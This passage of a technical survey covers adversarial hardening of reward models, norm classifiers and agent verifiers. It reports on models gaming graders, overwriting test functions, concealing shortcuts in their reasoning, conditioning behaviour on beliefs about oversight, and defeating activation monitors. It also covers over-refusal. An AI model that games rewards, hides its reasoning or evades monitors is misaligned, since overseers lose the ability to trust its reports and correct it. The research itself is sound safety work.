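| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor also preserved nearly all of the helpfulness gained in training, while Adv-RM lost some of it. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its reliance on disagreement between reward models, since two models trained on the same data share the same biases. The 2016 paper warned about this correlated failure.

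The last two rows use the same attacker's data in different ways. Beigi and colleagues say the gap between them arises because a policy can eventually find a way around a retrained reward model, whereas the auditor monitors every response throughout training. But the auditor's weights are also fixed during this stage, so the policy faces a stationary target in both cases. Two other differences, which the experiment does not separate, could account for the gap. The auditor reads internal activity instead of producing another score, and it went through many updates against the hacker, while the reward model was retrained once.

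Both attack and defence transferred to other kinds of exploit. A hacker trained only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length almost as well as sycophancy, and vice versa, but both were little better than guessing on code gaming. The sycophancy auditor still reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas an auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. If the same is true of norms, counterexamples of flattery might help a classifier recognise evasive answers, but it would need separate examples of theft.

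An auditor could read a norm classifier's activity in the same way, but it would need access to the classifier's internals and would not help where the original labels were wrong. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor can miss failures that come from the preference data.

### A critic that attacks the policy's output

*RLAC* (2025) returns to the 2016 arrangement, in which the judge's side does the searching. A generator writes a biography or a program, and a critic flags one probable error, such as a date in the biography or a test case that the program will fail. An external validator then checks only that point. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

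The reasoning behind this is that an output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement c. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when output a meets requirement c of task s and 0 when it does not, then

Π_c R(s, a, c) = min over c of R(s, a, c)

because a single failure makes both sides 0. Nobody can list every requirement, so the critic learns to find one that fails, and the generator maximises its expected reward against the critic's best choice.

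This approach requires much less checking. On eight-sentence biographies, it raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 65.3% to 88.9% with 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with about 439,000. In programming, it ran 192,000 test cases during training and did slightly better on average than a rival that ran 7.86 million.

Another experiment used a critic that did not learn. In the programming task, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the critic's usual objections. The share for a learning critic stayed above 39%. On biographies, the generator facing the fixed critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but it did so by stating fewer facts. In a further test, random verdicts replaced the validator's. The critic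 and generator kept adapting to each other, but without reliable outside information, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

For norm classifiers, a critic like this could reduce the labeller's work. It could flag a possible violation in the record of an episode, such as the delivery robot crossing the flower bed at step 40, and the labeller would only have to check that step on the map. This would be particularly useful when an agent commits a violation long before it collects the reward. However, an episode counts as acceptable whenever the critic flags the wrong thing, so violations the critic fails to identify are missed.

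### The four loops side by side

| Loop | Attacker | Target | Source of labels | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-classifier retraining | The policy, trained for task reward | The norm classifier | A person, a stronger model or a rule of inference | A round yields no counterexample, or the budget runs out |
| Adv-RM | A separate model, rewarded when two reward models disagree | One of the two reward models | The disagreement itself | The attack no longer works |
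| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A hacker policy, rewarded for high scores that look genuine | A fixed reward model and its auditor | Human preferences for genuine responses; a formula for exploits | Developers fix the auditor before training the real policy |
| RLAC | A critic that names a likely error | The generator's output | An external validator | A chosen number of rounds |

### Where the incentive to cheat comes from

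The norm-classifier loop differs most from the others in what the policy gains by deceiving the judge. A policy trained on a reward model maximises R, so any response that R overrates is worth producing, even if it serves no other purpose. Baldo and colleagues saw this when they trained a counselling model and a story-writing model on reward models alone. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling model's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

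A norm classifier would not produce habits like these. The policy maximises r − λ·f, where r is the task reward and f is the classifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1. Deceiving the classifier can therefore raise this total by at most λ on any step. The policy gains nothing from deception unless the classifier would otherwise penalise its conduct, and that conduct is worth pursuing only if it earns task reward. A reward model's score, by contrast, often has no upper limit, so the policy can keep raising it after the quality of its responses has started to fall.

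An attacker copied directly from Adv-RM would therefore waste effort on a norm classifier. It would collect every strange state that one classifier permits and another forbids, including many that no policy would ever seek out. A better reward for the attacker would be

r(s)·f₂(s) if f₁(s) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

where f₁ is the target, f₂ is a second classifier and the task reward r is never negative. This pays only for states that are profitable, permitted by the target and suspicious to the second classifier. It would still miss any loophole that both classifiers permit, so the ordinary policy would have to remain in the loop as a second attacker.

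The narrower incentive makes norm classifiers harder to test, because their loopholes depend on the task and developers have to search for them again whenever the agent gets a new task. With a reward model, developers can search for exploits using its scores alone, and the model keeps whatever robustness it gained from hardening when they use it to train another policy.

### Relative preferences and absolute violations

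Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the training loss is

−ln σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Nothing in this training marks a point below which a response is unacceptable.

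This is why Adv-RM doesn't need human labels. It relies only on an ordinary answer being better than gibberish, which is nearly always true. The equivalent rule for norms would rank familiar conduct above profitable, unfamiliar conduct, so it would wrongly reject the park path in the delivery example. Whether the path breaks a norm is a yes-or-no question, and comparing the path with the usual route can't answer it.

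Process reward models, which judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct, are more similar to norm classifiers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that rewrites correct steps. The generator scores 1 for an error that the model accepts, 0 for an error that the model detects and −1 if the step is still correct. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether the step is correct. Half of the model's training data are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the model keeps training on older kinds of error. Using this model to guide other models' solutions raised their accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

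These results suggest that the loop can work with absolute labels, at least where a reference solution exists, but social norms rarely have one. Juneja and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their game converges, but say they do not claim to reach its equilibrium with neural networks.

Baldo and colleagues combine the two kinds of judgement by subtracting 0.5 from the reward model's score for each of their penalties that applies. On an independent test of counselling, policies trained this way ended with an average of 3.84, compared with 3.39 for policies trained with the reward model alone. *IR³* (2026) describes a version that limits the part of the reward that comes from exploits. Constrained training limits a norm classifier's score in the same way, so methods for adjusting λ should carry over directly.

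### How far the policy can move

Training on a reward model usually includes a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises

R − β·KL

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the original ones. In Beigi and colleagues' final training stage, β was 0.05. Suppose an exploit requires 200 words of gibberish, each of which had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Producing it every time gives a KL of 200 × ln 10,000, or about 1,842, and costs 92 units of reward. That is prohibitive, so a policy trained this way will rarely discover the strangest weaknesses of its reward model.

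The same KL penalty does little to prevent a brief violation. If a language-model agent originally chose a forbidden bank transfer 1% of the time, choosing it every time gives a KL of ln 100, or 4.6, and a penalty of only 0.23. The penalty depends on how unusual the action was for the starting model, regardless of the harm it does. An agent that learns a game or a robot task from scratch has no sensible starting point to stay near. Results from chat models may therefore make a norm classifier look safer than it would be with such an agent.

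Another difference is that a norm classifier's inputs are harder to manipulate. A language model writes the text that the reward model scores, so it can produce any input. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent in an environment has to bring about the observations that deceive its judge. A delivery robot, for example, has to drive somewhere that gives its camera a misleading image, because it cannot change the pixels directly. Many of the inputs that would deceive its classifier may therefore be impossible to produce.

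This gives more protection when the classifier scores a log that the environment produces, such as a record of payments, because the agent can change the log only by acting differently. When the classifier instead scores the agent's own description of what it is about to do, the agent controls the input almost as completely as a chat model does, and attacks on reward models are a much better guide to what it might learn.

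## How is the classifier kept from forbidding too much?

A classifier that forbids everything never misses a violation, but an agent that obeys it can't do any work. Basic adversarial retraining pushes classifiers toward forbidding too much, because each round adds examples of violations and none of lawful conduct.

Part of the drift comes from the changing mix of training examples. Where a classifier cannot tell lawful states from violations, its best-fitting score f is the share of violations among the training examples of that kind. If retraining multiplies the ratio of violations to lawful examples by m, and the new violations resemble the old ones, it also multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) of every doubtful state by m. Suppose the data begin with 1,000 lawful examples and 100 violations, and several rounds add 300 more violations. Then m is 4, and a doubtful state's score rises from 0.25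 to 0.57, crossing a threshold of 0.5 without any new evidence about that state.

Developers can reverse this general shift by dividing the odds by m or by giving lawful examples more weight. The correction is rough because the counterexamples cluster around high-reward conduct instead of being a random sample of violations. Some of the best lawful conduct is close to these violations, like the park path beside the flower bed in the delivery example.

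### Measuring over-blocking

The simplest measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of lawful states that the classifier forbids. Even a low rate can make a false alarm likely over a whole episode. If each lawful state has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a lawful episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

The rate also counts every false alarm equally, although some cost far more than others. A second measure is the share of task reward that a lawful agent loses:

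loss = 1 − R_f / R\*

where R\* is the most that an agent can earn lawfully, and R_f is the most it can earn lawfully while also avoiding everything the classifier forbids. In the delivery example these are 6 and 4, so the loss is a third. If the classifier had wrongly forbidden route 5 instead of route 4, the false-alarm rate on the two lawful routes would still be 50%, but the loss would be zero.

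Developers rarely know R\*, but they can run the same honest agents under a stricter judge and a corrected one and compare the results. Buchanan, Linderman and Re did something similar in *Benchmarks as Software* with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that programs grade automatically. They found defects in the instructions, grading or setup of 28 tasks. Fixing these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so comparing agents with one another would not have revealed the problem. On the corrected tasks, 28.8% of the tokens that agents had spent on failed attempts went into work that the new version accepts as solvable.

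Over-blocking can also stop an agent from learning. Many training methods compare several attempts at a task and reinforce the better ones, which works only if the scores differ. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a checker that looked only at the final decision, nearly every attempt passed, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal. A classifier that blocked every attempt would have the same effect.

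Both measures depend on which lawful states are tested. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails for language models, discusses earlier experiments that reported false-alarm rates of 0.0–0.4%. The experimenters had used only images that the guardrail already classified as safe, and had rewritten any prompt that set off a false alarm, so the rate was bound to be low. Developers should therefore choose test states without consulting the classifier, and include lawful conduct that resembles violations. Ordinary test data barely showed the injury classifier's progress against attacks, and they can just as easily fail to show a rise in false alarms.

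### Lawful examples that look like violations

The most direct remedy is to include lawful examples in every training batch. Easy examples do little because the classifier already gives them low scores. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes chat models' excessive refusals to harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as those that use role-play or a hypothetical framing. The researchers had a model answer each such prompt four times, then trained it on one of the answers that was not a refusal.

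An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the method kept 91% of the prompts, dropping those the model refused four times in a row. If the refusals had been random, this would have happened on only about 0.1% of prompts, so the model's false alarms must have been concentrated on particular prompts. The model most needed correction on the 9% that were dropped, and a person or another model would have to supply the answers for those.

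Developers can also train the attacker to search for false alarms. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, starting from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrites a request and earns reward if the defender answers a harmful one or refuses a harmless one. The defender loses reward in both cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests in a test set fell from 70.1% to 6.8%, while the share of disguised harmless requests it answered rose from 99.2% to 99.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 65.9% to 11.8%, but the share of harmless requests it answered also fell, from 99.2% to 96.0%.

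The system also encouraged varied attacks and replayed old ones, so these results do not show how much the harmless requests contributed. A norm classifier would also need more labelling. Yu and colleagues started from requests that already had labels, but an attacker searching for wrongly forbidden states would find new, unlabelled states, which a labeller would have to confirm are lawful.

### Tuning the threshold

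Developers can also adjust the threshold τ without changing the classifier's weights. They collect lawful states that the classifier has not trained on, score them, and choose τ so that only a small share scores higher. To allow a false-alarm rate of 1% on 1,000 lawful states, they would set τ at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten states above it. The sample has to be large enough, because even if none of 300 lawful states exceeds the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

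Tuning the threshold takes little work, but it cannot change the order of the scores. At the end of the delivery example, the flower bed scores 0.8 and the paved path 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would let the robot use the path and keep it off the flowers. If the two scores were reversed, any threshold that permitted the path would also permit the flower bed. Tuning also requires the path to be in the developers' sample, but the courier never took it.

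A tuned threshold also goes out of date. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that training a policy against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives. Developers therefore have to retune the threshold after each round, using lawful conduct by the latest policy. The labeller has to pick out that conduct, because treating everything the policy does as lawful would raise the threshold until the policy's loopholes passed.

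### Supervised visits to forbidden states

None of this helps with lawful conduct that nobody has recorded or thought of. To find it, developers need to test forbidden states as described earlier, either in a simulator or with a person ready to intervene. If 5% of the forbidden states are really lawful, 60 tests chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing the states with the highest task reward first should reveal the false alarms that block the most reward sooner, but it will also turn up the violations that earn the most reward.

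Supervision is not enough for acts that cause immediate harm, such as sending a deceptive message to a real customer, and the labeller may not have enough context to judge these acts in a simulator.

### Can an honest agent still do the job?

Some false alarms appear only when an agent tries to finish a task. Two papers from 2026 include such attempts in a loop for hardening verifiers, the programs that grade the work of AI agents. Here, the equivalent of a loophole is a way to get full marks without doing the task, and a false alarm occurs when the verifier fails honest work.

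In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues reported in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that frontier models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifier's code. Their loop uses three agents. A "hacker" has up to three tries per round to get full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" studies the attempt and edits a copy of the verifier to reject it. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the edit takes effect; otherwise the system discards it and shows the fixer what went wrong. The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the run, which partly makes up for its being a weaker model than the attackers in the final tests. Fixers working on different tasks can also share their repairs.

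An experiment on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, showed that a verifier can end up rejecting honest solutions when there is no proper solver. To save computing time, the researchers replaced the solver with a single stored solution. The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 76% of the time against the original verifier and never against the final one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate fell from 61% to 0%. But the final verifier also rejected every honest solution by either model, whereas the original had accepted 98% of Gemini's and 90% of Claude's. The fixer had blocked the standard way of submitting code, which the task's instructions recommend. The stored solution did not use it, so it continued to pass.

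The researchers repaired this easily by showing the fixer an honest solution that had failed, which led it to relax two checks. The final verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped every attack. But when they relaxed the same checks in the round 5 verifier, the success rate of Gemini's attacks rose from 0% to 61%. That verifier had seemed secure only because it rejected nearly everything, and no one could tell this from the attack figures alone.

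Testing with a single solver can also give the wrong impression of how much the verifier forbids. In round 11 the fixer corrected part of the problem by itself. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude's, because the two models tend to write these programs differently. Two rounds later, repairs copied from other tasks had undone the correction.

When the solver was a language model working on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop did less damage to honest work but also stopped fewer attacks. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, or from 50% to 39% when the attacker had descriptions of published exploits. The model's success rate on honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. Zhong and colleagues call this drop in honest success "solution narrowing". Every repair must leave at least one solution open but may close others.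 In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest agents that used a slightly different method. Of three versions of the loop, the one that stopped the most unaided attacks also rejected the most honest work.

### Three checks on every repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this narrowing. The system first moves grading to a separate environment that the agent cannot alter. Each repair must then pass three checks. First, a reviewing model rejects edits that weaken the tests or change what counts as finishing the task. Second, the system replays every honest solution it has collected, and all of them must pass. Third, a solver that has seen neither the verifier's code nor a reference solution attempts the task. If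 it succeeds, the system adds its solution to the collection.

The hacker and fixer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and three stronger models tested the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each cell gives the success rate per attempt before and after hardening.

| Model | Honest work | Unaided attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
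| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

The defences hardly harmed honest work and held up fairly well against stronger attackers, except those that could read the verifier's code. Much of the gain comes from separate grading, which cut the success rate of Opus's unaided attacks to 30.1% before the first repair.

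Without the three checks, Opus's honest success rate ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%, with most of the loss coming within two rounds, but attacks with the verifier's code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%. Dropping only the replay reduced honest success to 87.6%, while dropping only the fresh solver left it at 91.5%. The fresh solver still caught mistakes that the replay missed. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, because the repaired system no longer passed along a file that the new solution needed. The fixer restored the file and kept its added checks against cheating.

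Neither paper reports how many repairs its checks rejected. According to the fixer's instructions in the October system, repairs are most often rejected because they break a legitimate solution.

The checks protected honest work less well on 155 automatically generated tasks, where Gemini's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The researchers also chose tasks that Luna could solve, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that the solver cannot complete honestly.

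Developers could use the same checks when they retrain a norm classifier. They would keep a collection of lawful episodes, replay it after every retraining, and have a new agent or a person do the job lawfully under the new classifier. A labeller would have to confirm that the new agent's conduct was lawful. Any episode that the classifier wrongly blocked would go back into the training data as a lawful example. Retraining a neural network shifts many scores at once, so this would be harder than repairing a verifier, where a fixer can change a single line of code. If every stored episode had to pass, developers might reject nearly every new classifier, so they would probably have to tolerate a few failures and prioritize the episodes that earn the most.

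### What robustness can cost in moral judgement

Judging social norms is very different from grading software. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) studied language models trained to act morally in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. In one version the reward depended on the models' actions, and in another a judge model scored their moral reasoning. Singh then attacked the models with five prompts that told them to put morality aside, for example by playing a scheming fictional character.

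On 200 yes-or-no questions from the ETHICS benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 78.0% before moral training and 66.5% after either version of the training. The trained models were also less accurate than the untrained one under every attack, though they appeared slightly more resistant. The attacks raised their accuracy by 2.5 to 2.7 points on average and lowered the untrained model's by 1.1 points. Models that received random rewards kept their accuracy, so the moral reward probably caused the loss. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new mistakes were false alarms or missed violations.

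The trained models did much better than the untrained model on 30 stories in which the agent chose among four actions. Singh rated each action from 0 to 1 for faults such as harm, deception and selfishness. The attacks raised the average fault score by 0.162 for the untrained model and by only 0.031 for the model rewarded for its reasoning. In a larger test with 205 stories, the increases were 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.030 for a version that was also trained on hostile prompts. Fictional characters remained the most effective attack. The scores measure only how bad the chosen action was, and the stories have no task reward, so a model that always picked the most timid option could score well but be useless as an agent.

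## What does it mean when the agent stops finding loopholes?

Many versions of the retraining loop stop after a round that produces no counterexamples. That result alone does not show whether the policy searched hard and found nothing or always picked the most timid option.

The agent may stop finding loopholes for four reasons. The classifier may have none left. The agent may be too weak to find the ones that remain. The labeller may miss the same violations as the classifier, so the agent keeps committing them and the labeller keeps marking them as acceptable. Or the agent may now be committing violations where nobody checks. The delivery robot might have stopped crossing gardens and begun leaving parcels where they block a wheelchair ramp, which harms people only after the recording of the trip has ended.

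The list of candidates gives a first clue. If the labeller shares the classifier's blind spot, the round will usually have candidates, all of them cleared. But developers may remove this clue by raising b, the highest reward they know to be lawful, to match the best cleared candidate. A violation that the labeller wrongly cleared then no longer exceeds b, so it never comes up for review again.

### Is the attacker strong enough?

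Developers can test whether the policy is able to find loopholes by planting one. They train a copy of the classifier on data in which one known violation is labeled "lawful", then train the policy against that copy. If the policy misses the planted loophole, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

In *Steering RL Training*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, earned reward for solving programming problems, but it could also overwrite the function that tested its answers. It learned to do so in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps. That loophole was simple, so an attacker that has missed a similar one after several hundred steps probably has a fault in its training.

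Success on planted loopholes is weaker evidence than failure. If a policy finds ten out of ten, its true success rate on loopholes of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Developers can also plant only the kinds of loophole they have thought of. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds or changes training examples for a related purpose, which is to expose a defence at its weakest, because standard tests measure only the defence's average performance.

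Researchers who attack classifiers have a checklist for this problem, which Carlini and colleagues drew up in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as adapting the attack to the defence, using several different kinds of attack, and verifying that each attack has converged. For a policy, the last check means training for longer and seeing whether the task reward still rises. This would not catch every weak attacker, since the attackers that made some Go defenders look strong had probably got stuck on a strategy that only partly worked. A rule like Adv-RM's, which ends the loop when the attack stops working, is only as reliable as these checks.

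Passing tests against the same attackers every time is not enough to show that a classifier is safe. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists eight assumptions that the robustness literature relies on without validating. The one it ranks as most consequential is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety.

### Does the labeller miss the same violations?

A second labeller can expose a blind spot if it works from different evidence. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured cheating by coding agents with tests the agent had not seen, a language-model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. It compared these methods with one another and with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests added very little. For the delivery robot, the equivalents might be a log of gate sensors, a person with a map, and a model that reads the trip record. Developers would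 learn most by using them to recheck the candidates that the usual labeller cleared.

Replacing the labeller with a stronger model of the same type may not help as much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 cases in which a judge gave a response credit that a panel of three other models unanimously rejected. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Overall, 36.0% came from accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, 34.6% from crediting something the response never stated, and 29.4% from matching the requirement too loosely. This similarity is a reason to expect that a policy which gets past one judge will sometimes get past the other, though it doesn't prove that the two judges were wrong about the same responses.

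### Two worlds with the same record

It would take far fewer resources to detect missed violations from the training record, perhaps from an odd jump in reward or an unusual pattern in the classifier's scores, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method of this kind can be guaranteed to work.

They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer that a language model gives. Let R be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Now compare two worlds with the same verifier. In world A, every accepted answer is correct. In world B, some accepted answers are wrong. The argument runs as follows:

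1. Training starts from the same model in both worlds and uses the same random numbers, so the two records are identical at the start.
2. Suppose the records are identical up to some step. The next question and the model's answer depend only on the record and the random numbers, so they are the same in both worlds.
3. The verifier gives that answer the same reward in both worlds, because R doesn't depend on c. Training therefore makes the same update, and the records are still identical after this step. By induction, they remain identical for the whole run.
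4. A monitor is any procedure that turns the record into an alarm or no alarm. From identical records, it produces the same result.
5. The right result is no alarm in world A and an alarm in world B. The monitor is therefore wrong in one of them.

The record in this proof includes every question, answer and verdict, as well as the model's probabilities and gradients, so better logs don't help. If the random numbers differ between the worlds, the records match only in their statistics, and the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

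Moya and colleagues extend the result in two ways. First, even if developers know that some accepted answers are wrong, no monitor of the record is guaranteed to identify which ones. For any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time. Second, no correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without also making right ones rarer, because in another possible world the right and wrong answers trade places and the same correction does harm.

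For a norm classifier, the equivalent of accepting a wrong answer is permitting a violation. Suppose that in world A delivery robots may use the paved path through the park, and in world B the city has banned them from it. Before any retraining, the log has the same entry in both worlds, route 4 with a reward of 6 and a violation score of 0.2, so no analysis of the log can reveal the ban.

The retraining loop adds a labeller, who could know about the ban. But if the labeller works from an old copy of the city's rules and marks the path as allowed in both worlds, the labels are the same too. Moya and colleagues hold the verifier fixed, but their induction also covers a classifier that changes between rounds, as long as its retraining labels are the same in both worlds. The loop therefore cannot rule out a blind spot that the labeller shares. Finding out whether there is one requires information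 that differs between the worlds, such as a complaint from the park keeper.

The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but norm classifiers raise false alarms. The conclusion still holds with such errors, because allowing them only adds more possible worlds. A more important limit is that the proof concerns guarantees. If developers know that every violation they care about leaves a trace, such as crushed flowers, they can rule out worlds with violations and no traces. A record that includes the traces then becomes informative.

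The rubric study gives an example of such extra knowledge. It had the model in training write answers with the grading criteria in view, then compared how probable the model found those answers with and without the criteria. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model writes as though it had the criteria in mind. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. When the judge was weak, the measure levelled off or fell midway through training, while the reward kept rising to the end. The measure uses no outside judge, but it uses the text of the criteria and the model's own understanding of them, neither of which comes from the verifier's verdicts.

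### What audits add

An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how misleading a record of accepted answers can be. A small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

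In another set of runs, an auditor checked whether accepted answers were correct, and the results were used to train against the wrong ones. When the auditor checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when it checked a random quarter. These figures are a best case because the audits had no errors and the task had one simple trick.

Random selection matters as well as accuracy. Moya and colleagues point out that their estimate covers only answers with some chance of an audit. The norm-classifier loop never selects states that earn b or less. This is usually sensible, but if retraining has wrongly blocked the robot's best lawful routes, the policy may turn to an unlawful route that earns 3. That is less than the courier's 4, so the loop will never select it.

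A random sample of everything the policy does would catch this. If 3,000 randomly chosen steps contain no violations, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That may still be too high, since a fleet of robots taking a million steps a day could commit up to 1,000 violations daily. The sample also covers only what the log records. To learn about the blocked ramp, developers would have to visit some of the addresses or ask the people who live there.

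### When the written norm leaves something out

A labeller who applies the rules perfectly can also clear harmful conduct that the rules don't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this with medical questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a strong language model judged whether each response met them. A panel of three frontier models then compared responses from the model before and after training. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when it didn't.

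On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The overall decline was smaller with a stronger judge than with a weak one, but it did not disappear.

The researchers suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing facts that a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once.

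Norms consist largely of the kind of criteria that these rubrics lacked. A written rule against entering gardens and flower beds doesn't cover wheelchair ramps, so a labeller who applies only that rule will report no violations even if the robot blocks a ramp. Developers could check for such gaps with a comparison like the one without a rubric. They would show reviewers the robot's trips from the first and last rounds, without the written rules, and ask which they would rather have in their street. If reviewers prefer the earlier trips even though the later ones contain fewer listed violations, developers need to rewrite the rules before retraining the classifier.

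### Has the policy learned the norm?

A round may also be empty only because the policy expects the classifier to score its actions. In the earlier example, lawful work earns 10, a shortcut earns 18 and the penalty is 10. A policy that expects every action to be scored stays lawful, because the shortcut would net only 8. If it expects only half its actions to be scored, the shortcut is worth 13 on average, so it takes the shortcut. This policy stays lawful only while it puts the chance of a penalty above 80%, whereas one that had learned the norm would stay lawful at any probability.

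Small networks trained on games probably don't form such expectations, but language models can. *Why do models task game* examines why models pursue a score instead of the task the user intended, and finds that DeepSeek v4 Pro's choice depends causally on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's abilities. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published an excerpt in which a model decides to obey an instruction not to write code after reasoning that any code it ran would be visible. Developers can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on such beliefs by varying what they tell it about monitoring while keeping the task the same.

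A small run at Google, which contributed to no released model, shows that training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning can change what the model writes more than what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

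In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Someone judging the run by its mentions would have thought the problem was more than half solved. Using a norm classifier to score an agent's own account of its plans can lead to the same mistake. Penalising actions and leaving the reasoning out of training is safer, because the labeller can then still use the reasoning as evidence.

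A November 2026 experiment had a better outcome, although it too put pressure on the model's reasoning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on competition programming problems. The instructions described known flaws in the grading software and told the model not to exploit them, but ordinary training still led it to do so frequently.

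Before that training began, the researchers built a monitor, a small network that reads the model's internal activity and scores each word or word fragment for signs of cheating. They trained it on examples, written by another language model, of cheating, of considering cheating but deciding against it, and of simply solving the problem. Then they froze the monitor and used it in two ways.

The first was reward shaping. Any fragment that scored above 0.5 received a penalty of 4, and a response with at least 20 fragments above 0.7 lost the 4-point bonus for passing the tests. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, though they lasted twice as long as the original training. On 1,061 new problems, the models also produced more honest solutions than the untrained model or one trained without the monitor. A simpler monitor worked equally well.

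The alternative, a direct penalty, was less reliable. It includes the monitor's score in the training loss, so training adjusts the model's weights to lower the score directly. One of the four versions held cheating to a low level in two of three runs, and the other three eventually failed in every run.

The researchers ran 278 known examples of cheating through the finished models. The monitors still flagged nearly all of them after reward shaping, but after the direct penalty no monitor flagged any at its original threshold, even in the two runs where cheating had stayed low. The absence of flags in the direct-penalty runs therefore didn't show that the model was honest. One monitor could still rank cheating above honest work almost perfectly, so a new threshold might have made it work again, but the researchers did not try this.

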